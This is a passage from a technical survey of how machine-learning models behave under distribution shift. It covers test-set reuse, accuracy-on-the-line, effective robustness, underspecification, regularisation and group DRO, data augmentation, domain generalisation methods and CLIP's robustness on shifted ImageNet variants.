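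The correction also lowered the slope for ImageNet from 1.13, in their analysis of the original scores, to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better ImageNet models lost less accuracy on the new test set. This weakens the evidence against adaptive overfitting but does not remove it, because a slope of about one still means that gains on the old test set carried over in full. Engstrom and colleagues did not reanalyse CIFAR-10, where the slope was much steeper.

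Their correction explains the drop, but the models are still just as brittle. Most of the lost accuracy came from pictures that were slightly less clear to people but still had correct labels. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues also found that the new pictures hardest for the models had little effect on people's average accuracy.

### One test set and thousands of submissions

A remade test set always differs a little from the original, which makes it hard to tell adaptive overfitting from distribution shift. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a better comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition. Their scores on the private part, which they see only at the end, determine the winner. A model that has overfitted to the public part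 should do worse on the private part.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions. In the 34 that used accuracy, most average differences fell within two points of zero and were about equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the five competitions with larger differences, one had a split that wasn't properly random, and the other four had very little test data, such as a public part with 90 examples or a test set of brain recordings from seven people.

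Roelofs and colleagues also looked separately at the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit. In one of the largest competitions, with over 24,000 submissions, this group's public scores were about one point too high. Statistical tests found more differences between public and private scores than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it usually raised scores by less than a point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the site's data, also reports that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably.

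People can reuse a large test set many times without making its scores very misleading. But the public and private parts of the test set come from the same distribution, so similar scores on both are no evidence that a winning model would work on data from elsewhere.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight lines that Recht and colleagues found also appear with larger shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the original. For several kinds of shift, the points fell close to a line.

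The fit is best on a probit scale, which converts accuracy into a number of standard deviations. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an accuracy of 50% becomes $\Phi^{-1}(0.50) = 0$, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}) + v$$

The probit scale removes the conflict between points and ratios in the CIFAR-10 table. From the top row to the bottom, the four models lost 0.45, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.45, so the best and the worst lost almost exactly the same amount.

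Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce this pattern. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

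Making the pictures harder on average raises $\mu$, which lowers every classifier's probit accuracy by the same amount. The researchers present this only as an illustration, since a real picture's difficulty may differ between classifiers.

$R^2$ is 1 when all the points lie exactly on the fitted line. Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.996 for the remade ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For camera-trap pictures from new places, it was 0.88 among networks pretrained on ImageNet but 0.54 among those trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

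Bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues do not predict such lines. They guarantee that shifted accuracy is predictable only when it is close to the original accuracy, but on these datasets it was much lower and still predictable. When a line holds, the model with the higher held-out score will usually be better on the shifted data too, so the score is still useful under shift. But developers need labelled examples from the shifted distribution to know where the line is, or whether there is one.

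### Effective robustness

If better models usually do better everywhere, a new training method may raise accuracy on shifted data merely by raising accuracy in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that subtracts this general improvement. They fit a line $\beta$ to ordinary models and define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

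$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big)$$

For example, the line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet before the correction puts accuracy on the new test set at 1.11 times accuracy on the original set, minus 20.2 points. The two classifiers below are invented.

| | Original test set | New test set | Prediction from the line | Effective robustness |
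|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 75% | 68% | 63.1% | +4.9 points |
| Classifier B | 85% | 73% | 74.2% | −1.2 points |

Classifier B gets more of the new pictures right, so it is the better choice for them. A researcher would find classifier A more interesting, because something about it reduced the effect of the shift. If the same method also worked on a model as accurate as B, the result would be better than either classifier.

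A method can also raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that the method produces in a model. On a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. Their accuracy fell less between the easy and hard frames, mostly because it was lower on the easy ones.

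Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a method meant to improve robustness. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, such as new photographs rather than artificially damaged ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it added only one or two points on new photographs, and one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

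The amount of training data does not seem to affect effective robustness by itself. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that, on these natural shifts, training on a random part of the same data changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, settings or training time also moved it along the line but not off it. CLIP lies well above the line for ordinary ImageNet models.

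### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift for Camelyon17, a dataset in the WILDS collection. The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one, so held-out scores would give a hospital little help in choosing among them.

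Small details of a shift can determine whether models' accuracies on the original and shifted test sets follow a linear trend. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures, the $R^2$ of the linear fit was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

A held-out score is uninformative when it is only weakly related to performance on changed inputs, and misleading when the relationship is negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for negative relationships in Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks for one to ten passes through the training data. For nearly all the networks, the versions that scored higher on familiar hospitals tended to score lower on the new one.

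The differences on familiar hospitals were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of last layers with a penalty that discouraged them from relying on the same features. This gave a much wider range of models. In some of the plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones and then fell, so the best model for the new hospital was not the best on the held-out data. When the researchers kept only the models with ten passes and combined all ten networks in one plot, the negative trend was no longer visible.

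Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such trends for similar reasons. Researchers who discard every model without an excellent held-out score can't find out whether any of them would have done better under shift. On four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where background is the spurious cue, Teney and colleagues found negative relationships to varying degrees. They attribute these to spurious cues, as in the two-cue calculation, but admit that nobody knows how common such cases are.

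Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious cue for the label. With correct labels, networks that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. When they corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, networks that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. When training stopped short of a perfect fit, the relationship was positive, though weaker than with correct labels.

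To fit a wrongly labelled picture, a network has to use some detail that happens to set it apart, such as a patch of cloud. Many small weights on irrelevant details do little harm while those details vary as they did in training. If a shift changes many of the details at once, the effects can add up and change the answer. More data does not necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to fit. In a simple linear experiment with some wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that more data raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one. The satellite experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely, because few real datasets have labels as bad as the ones it used.

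### Equal scores and different behaviour

The tissue classifiers that had equal held-out scores but very different results at the new hospital are an example of underspecification. A task is underspecified when the training data and method allow several rules that do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. According to Teney and colleagues, D'Amour's team got a wide range of results on Camelyon17 by changing only the random seed, which sets such things as a network's starting weights.

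The same thing happens with language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT repeatedly on the MNLI sentence pairs with different random seeds. Teney and colleagues report that the resulting models had similar scores on MNLI but varied widely on HANS, the test on which word overlap is often misleading. A developer who trained BERT once could not have known from its MNLI score how well it would do on HANS. For the same reason, single-run results in any comparison of brittle models deserve some caution.

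A larger held-out set would measure each model's accuracy more precisely, but it would not solve this problem, because two rules can have exactly the same accuracy on the training distribution and still differ elsewhere. Comparing the models' answers on new inputs is more useful and needs no labels. If two models disagree on 30% of the new pictures, at least one is wrong on each of those pictures, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and one model must be wrong on at least 15% of the new pictures. Agreement does not show that the models are right, because models that share a shortcut can all give the same wrong answer.

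### Choosing models on shifted data

Developers usually set aside a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, to choose between models or decide when to stop training. If the validation set comes from the training distribution, these choices favour any cue that works there. Teney and colleagues found, in experiments on Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers from different years, that the stopping point with the best in-distribution accuracy often did not have the best accuracy under distribution shift.

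The obvious remedy is to use a validation set whose inputs have also shifted. Artificially corrupted images are the easiest to produce, but Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes at most weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Real examples from a new source are a better guide, but someone has to collect and label them.

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, includes validation data that differ in distribution from the training data. For the tissue images, the validation set comes from one hospital and the final test set from another, and neither hospital supplied training images. Models chosen using shifted validation data performed about as well as or slightly better on the final test than models chosen using in-distribution data. A gain this small is plausible because the validation hospital may differ from the training hospitals in other ways than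 the test hospital does, and because a validation set can only help choose among models that have already been trained.

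## Regularisation, early stopping and data augmentation under shift

Weight decay, dropout, early stopping and data augmentation are standard ways to reduce overfitting. The first three leave the training examples unchanged, so they add no evidence about which cues will stay predictive after a shift. Augmentation changes the examples, and how much it helps depends on how closely those changes resemble the shift.

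### What weight decay, dropout and early stopping do

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

An L2 penalty shrinks every weight by the same small proportion at each step of gradient descent, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Dropout sets a random subset of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, which stops the network from depending on any one of them. Early stopping ends training before the network has fully fitted the training examples, often when the error on a validation set stops falling.

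Regularisation, early stopping and data augmentation all make it harder for a network to fit the peculiarities of single examples. They are meant to reduce the overfitting term, $E_{\text{held}} - E_{\text{train}}$, but often raise the training error. None of them uses information about the shifted distribution.

Regularisation, early stopping and data augmentation have only a modest effect even on overfitting. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10. It got 85.75% of the test pictures right with neither weight decay nor augmentation, 86.03% with weight decay, and 89.31% with random cropping, a simple form of augmentation. In every case it fitted the training pictures perfectly. A larger Inception network trained with regularisation still learned about 90% of the labels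 when ImageNet's labels were randomised. The researchers conclude that regularisation often improves accuracy on new examples but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Shrinking the weights of both cues

In the cow and camel calculation, the best weights were 2.20 for shape and 2.94 for background. The two cues disagree in a photograph of a cow in a desert, and the rule answers "camel" with 68% confidence. Halving both weights moves the total closer to zero but keeps its sign, so the rule still answers "camel", now with 59% confidence. The sign stays the same for every photograph, so the rule is exactly as accurate as before and makes the same mistakes when the background is misleading.

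Dropout on the two cues has this effect. Suppose training deletes each cue half the time and doubles any cue that remains, the usual way to keep the scores on the same scale. Because the cues are independent given the class, the best weight for one does not depend on whether the other is present. The doubling therefore halves both weights.

Weight decay does not shrink the two weights by exactly the same proportion, but it can't change the decisions either. Let $d$ be the background's weight minus the shape's weight. When the cues disagree, the rule follows the background if $d$ is positive. In training, the cues disagree and the background is right in 9.5% of photographs, and they disagree and the shape is right in 4.5%. The sum of the weights matters only when the cues agree, so we can find the best $d$ separately, by minimising

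$$0.095\,\ln(1+e^{-d}) + 0.045\,\ln(1+e^{d}) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}d^2$$

At $d = 0$ the penalty is flat, while the sum of the other two terms slopes downwards, so the minimum is at a positive $d$ however large $\lambda$ is. Early stopping makes no difference, for a similar reason. If training starts with both weights at zero and takes small steps, $d$ becomes positive at the first step and stays positive, so the background determines the prediction no matter when training stops.

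This calculation takes the cues as given and assumes unlimited training data. A real network must also learn its features, and it has only a limited number of examples whose background suggests the wrong label. Regularisation can matter for both reasons, and it can help or harm.

### Features that weight decay removes

Zhang and Bottou tested how weight decay affects features. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on one collection of tiny photographs, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer for another collection. The two collections were CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100.

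| Network trained on | Weight decay | Accuracy on that collection | Accuracy on the other, with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight | 94.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Slight | 76.8% | 75.9% |

Weight decay improved accuracy on the original task and reduced it on the new one when transferring in either direction. Zhang and Bottou's explanation is that weight decay tends to destroy redundant features, even ones that would be useful on another distribution, because they add to the penalty without lowering the loss.

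The loss was over 20 points in one direction and only three in the other, perhaps because separating 100 classes takes more features than separating ten. As in their ImageNet experiment, the classes changed too, so the evidence about brittleness is indirect. But a developer who chose the amount of weight decay by held-out accuracy would have picked the features that transferred worse.

Weight decay seems to have helped in the bracket experiment of Li and colleagues by removing unneeded parts of the network. Some of their one-layer transformers trained without it judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. These models could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, where they were at least 99% accurate, because it gets half of the unbalanced training strings wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from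 early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on strings like those they had seen. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay counted brackets instead.

Weight decay made the models follow a systematic rule more consistently, but which rule they followed depended on their depth. Two-layer models became more likely to check that the brackets were properly nested. Three-layer models became more likely just to count the brackets, which is a harmful effect if the designers want them to check nesting.

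Both results fit the idea that weight decay removes whatever does not reduce the training loss. In one case it probably removed useful features and in the other a misleading tendency, and the training data alone could not have shown which was which.

### Regularisation with a loss for the worst-off group

Regularisation can do much more for a brittle model if developers also change the loss. Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) divides the training examples into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

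$$\max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) trained models on Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI, with a group for each combination of label and spurious cue. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

With the usual settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and it no longer mattered much which group the formula picked out. But they generalised poorly to new members of the rare groups. A network trained with the ordinary loss got 100% of the worst Waterbirds group right in training and 60.0% in testing, although its average accuracy fell by less than three points.

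Sagawa and colleagues then regularised the networks until they could no longer fit every training example. For the image networks, they increased weight decay by a factor of 1,000 or more, and in separate runs they stopped training early. The table gives test accuracy for the group on which each network did worst.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
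| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Usual | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | Usual | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the ordinary loss, strong regularisation reduced accuracy on the worst group in both image datasets. A strongly regularised network can't fit every training example, and errors on a group of 56 pictures barely affect the average loss. Group DRO gives those errors more weight, so the network has to learn features that work for the rare group, and regularisation keeps it from memorising the group's members instead. Average accuracy was at most a few points lower than with the usual settings.

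Not every regulariser worked on every model. Stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MNLI, and BERT fit almost all its training examples even with its usual dropout.

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, explain the same pattern more generally. Changing a loss affects behaviour on the training examples, and this is useful only if behaviour on new examples is similar. They guarantee the similarity with differential privacy, a method developed to protect people whose records are in a training set. It limits how much any one example can alter the weights and adds random noise to each step. A number $\varepsilon$ measures how much influence a single example can still have. Ignoring a second, usually tiny, term, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can then differ between training examples and new ones by at most

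$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

This bound is 5 percentage points for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but 46 for $\varepsilon = 1$, so the guarantee is strong only when the privacy is strong. On CelebA, showing the network more pictures of blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy, had little effect under ordinary training but improved accuracy on that group under private training. Adding noise to the training steps without the formal privacy guarantee gave results comparable to the best existing methods on five datasets.

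The guarantee covers only new examples from the training distribution. Group DRO has a similar limit, because it prepares a model for any mixture of the groups in its training set but not for a form absent from all of them.

### Augmentation changes the training distribution

Zhang and colleagues count data augmentation as regularisation, but it differs from other kinds because it changes $P_{\text{train}}(x)$. A developer who shifts or crops a photograph and keeps the label "cow" adds the information that the animal's position in the frame is part of the form.

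In the two-cue calculation, a little of this information is enough to change the best rule. Suppose developers take a share $r$ of the photographs and replace the background with one of the two kinds, chosen at random. The background then indicates the right class in $0.95(1-r) + 0.5r$ of the photographs. Once $r$ exceeds one-ninth, this falls below the shape's 90%, and the best rule follows the shape whenever the cues disagree. But the developers have to know that the background is the problem. Random cropping or added noise would leave the link between background and label intact.

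Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that the benefit of augmentation can be very narrow. They trained networks like ResNet-50 on pictures from 16 classes, using a different kind of distortion for each network. Each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than chance on uniform noise, which makes each pixel randomly lighter or darker. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

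Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two more networks, each trained on eight distortions, handled all of those well but correctly classified only 11% to 14% of pictures that had the one kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

### AugMix and unfamiliar damage

Later methods used more varied augmentation. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes three altered copies of a picture, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels. It blends the copies in random proportions, then blends the result with the original. Blending allows a lot of variety while keeping the picture recognisable.

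The method also changes the loss. Let $p$ be the network's predicted probabilities for the original picture, and $p'$ and $p''$ its predictions for two augmented versions. Training minimises

$$\ell(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p, p', p'')$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average and is zero when they are identical. The extra term rewards the network for giving the same answer whatever the augmentation did.

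The researchers left out operations that overlapped with the damage in ImageNet-C, such as changes to brightness and contrast, and used no noise or blur. Even so, a ResNet-50's corruption score improved from 80.6 to 68.4 (lower is better), and its error on clean pictures fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. On a damaged version of CIFAR-10, a single random chain of operations cut another network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and the full method cut it to 11.2%, with both the blending and the extra loss term contributing.

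Careless augmentation can change an image's content and so make its label wrong. Changing a bird's colours, for instance, may make it look like another species, and training on the old label then teaches the network a mistake.

### Similarity between augmentation and damage

AugMix uses no blur, yet some of its largest gains came on pictures with motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest that this is because laying a sideways-shifted copy of a picture over the original produces something that looks like blur. An augmentation can therefore prepare a network for a kind of damage that researchers believed they had kept out of training.

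To measure the similarity, they represented each alteration $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained with standard augmentation only. They then found the distance from the typical damage $c$ to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations $a$:

$$\min_{a}\;\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

They used the closest augmentation rather than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. In a test that mixed two augmentations, impulse noise and motion blur, error on pictures with impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

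Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentation operations and tested them on 15 kinds of image damage. Networks generally made fewer errors when their augmentation was closer to the damage. The rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 kinds, but the relationship was weak for changes in brightness.

They then built a new test from ten kinds of damage, such as sparkles and checkerboards, chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. They set the severity so that a network trained with only standard augmentation had similar error rates on both tests, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one. The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced these error rates.

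| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new damage |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (operations chosen by an automatic search) | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Repainted pictures added to ordinary ones | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in a square patch) | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. Several strong networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new corruptions, which suggests that these are not simply harder.

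The average for the new test also combines very different results. Using AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced errors by 31 points on one kind of regular noise but by only about two on dark sparkles. Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the kinds of damage to a test set. By that comparison, 15 kinds of damage are a very small test set, and researchers should hold back some that look quite different from the rest.

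Augmentation is still a main line of research on damaged images, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) says it consistently improves robustness. Mintun and colleagues' result does not contradict this, since AugMix helped on both tests. But the improvement on one set of distortions poorly predicts the improvement on another.

### Artificial typos and real ones

Text augmentation has a similar range. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) added random typos to the training text of systems that translate into English. They left 60% of the words unchanged and gave the rest one of four errors in equal shares: a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped. They tested the systems on misspellings that people had really made, taken from corrections on Wikipedia and,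 for Czech, from corrected essays.

The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. The German system scored 34.20 on clean text. When they misspelt every word for which they had a real misspelling, about 39% of the total, its score fell to 12.49. The system trained with artificial typos scored 33.53 on clean text and 23.34 on the misspelt text, recovering half of the loss. The recovery was smaller for French (28%) and Czech (21%).

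Removing typos with missing letters from the training mixture lowered the German score on misspelt text to 14.96, whereas removing those with swapped letters hardly changed it. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that missing and extra letters help because they change the distances between the other letters, so the system learns to recognise a word when its parts have moved. This may be why training with only swapped and wrong letters did not help with real misspellings in an earlier experiment by Belinkov and Bisk.

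The artificial typos made almost no difference on Reddit posts. Scores changed from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. The posts had few ordinary misspellings but differed from the training text in other ways, including new words, emoticons, unusual grammar and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". Random letter changes would rarely produce these, and they would not have taught the *Wall Street Journal* tagger that "heart" can be a verb either.

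### Methods designed for unseen domains

Some training methods are meant to prepare a model for a shift that nobody has described in advance. They use examples from several sources, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, to find something that stays the same in all of them, in the hope that it will also stay the same in a new domain.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same last layer is best in every training domain. Suppose the cow and camel photographs come from two regions. The shape predicts the animal correctly 90% of the time in both, but the background does so 98% of the time in one and 92% in the other. The best weight for the shape is 2.20 in both regions. The best weight for the background is $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.89$ in one and $\ln(0.92/0.08) \approx 2.44$ in the other, so IRM should reject the background. If the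 background had predicted the animal correctly 95% of the time in both regions, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it.

Group DRO can succeed or fail here depending on how developers define the groups. If the groups are the two regions, the one with the higher loss is where the background is right 92% of the time, and even there the background is a better cue than the shape. The best weights for that region are 2.20 for the shape and 2.44 for the background, so the model still follows the background when the two cues disagree. With groups like those of Sagawa and colleagues, which separate cows on grass from cows in the desert, the background's best weight would be zero.

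Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight such methods on seven collections of images. They gave every method the same networks and the same number of attempts to find good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all. Each test used a domain absent from training. The table shows four of the nine methods, including CORAL, which makes the average and spread of the features match across domains. "Coloured digits" is an artificial dataset in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label to a different degree in each domain.

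| Method | Average accuracy, settings chosen on training domains | Average accuracy, settings chosen on the test domain | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

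No method beat ordinary training's average score by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. On the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues, with settings chosen on the training domains, ordinary training scored 47.2% and the best method 49.3%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Ordinary training also outperformed the best earlier results the researchers had found on four standard collections, which they attribute to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

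On the coloured digits, the kind of problem IRM was designed for, it beat ordinary training by almost 12 points, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled examples from the test domain. In real use, developers who had such examples could add them to the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without labelled test-domain examples.

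These results are compatible with the large gains Sagawa and colleagues reported. Their groups isolated a known spurious cue, and the test used the same groups, whereas in the domain comparison no method had information about how the test domain would differ. Hill and colleagues' 2025 result on last-layer retraining is consistent with this explanation, since it also depended on better-balanced groups.

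The comparison covers the methods and networks available in 2020, so it can't rule out a better method since. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that some of the tests are realistic. They ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons, when collecting a small set of labelled cartoons would be the easiest solution.

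## Image models trained on web-scale images and text

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that came with them. In 2021, it did far better on drawings, sketches and oddly posed objects than a network trained on ImageNet, although it had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. Later tests found that other changes to the input still cause errors, both in CLIP and in newer models that answer questions about pictures.

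### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch.

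Let $v_i$ be the vector for picture $i$ and $t_j$ the vector for caption $j$, both scaled to length one. Their dot product $v_i \cdot t_j$ measures how similar they are. The loss for picture $i$ is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\,v_i \cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,v_i \cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

This is the usual classification loss, with the $N$ captions in the batch as the classes. The learned temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. A second loss measures how well the model picks the right image for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two. Larger batches include more varied and difficult wrong captions. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, note that such models typically train on batches of tens of thousands of pairs.

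To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25 and the temperature is 0.01. The difference divided by the temperature is 5, so CLIP gives "cow" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 99%. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the task. The user can add a class by writing another caption.

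CLIP's loss rewards any feature that helps to pick the right caption from the batch. If only one caption mentions a cow and only its picture shows a pasture, the model can match the two by the grass alone. CLIP can therefore learn spurious cues from the web, just as other networks learn them from ImageNet.

### CLIP's results on shifted versions of ImageNet

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares its best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of the standard ImageNet test pictures correctly, so better accuracy on those pictures does not explain any difference between the models on the other tests.

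| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The remade ImageNet test set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard for ImageNet networks) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

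CLIP gained less than six points on the remade test set, which is very similar to the original, and 35 points or more on the others. The largest gain, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative because that test set consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The network CLIP is compared with is closely related to ResNet-50, so it was bound to do badly on them. The results on sketches and ObjectNet don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of CLIP's effective robustness.

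Radford and colleagues also fitted a classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. The classifier evidently learned things from the labels that helped with ImageNet's own pictures but not with the other forms.

### Backgrounds still matter

Kuhn and colleagues tested newer image encoders on ImageNet-9, the set of objects pasted onto other backgrounds. They trained three encoders of the same design on about 92 million captioned web pictures, changing only the training objective. The first used CLIP's loss. The second used the loss from SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that classifies each picture-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. The third used their own method, LeVLJEPA, which learns only from matching pairs. It trains the image and text encoders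 so that each one's vector predicts the other's, with an extra term that keeps the vectors spread out, because otherwise every picture could get the same vector.

They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features, using the original photographs. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds, which is the measure Xiao and colleagues recommended.

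| Training objective | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP's loss | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.3 points |

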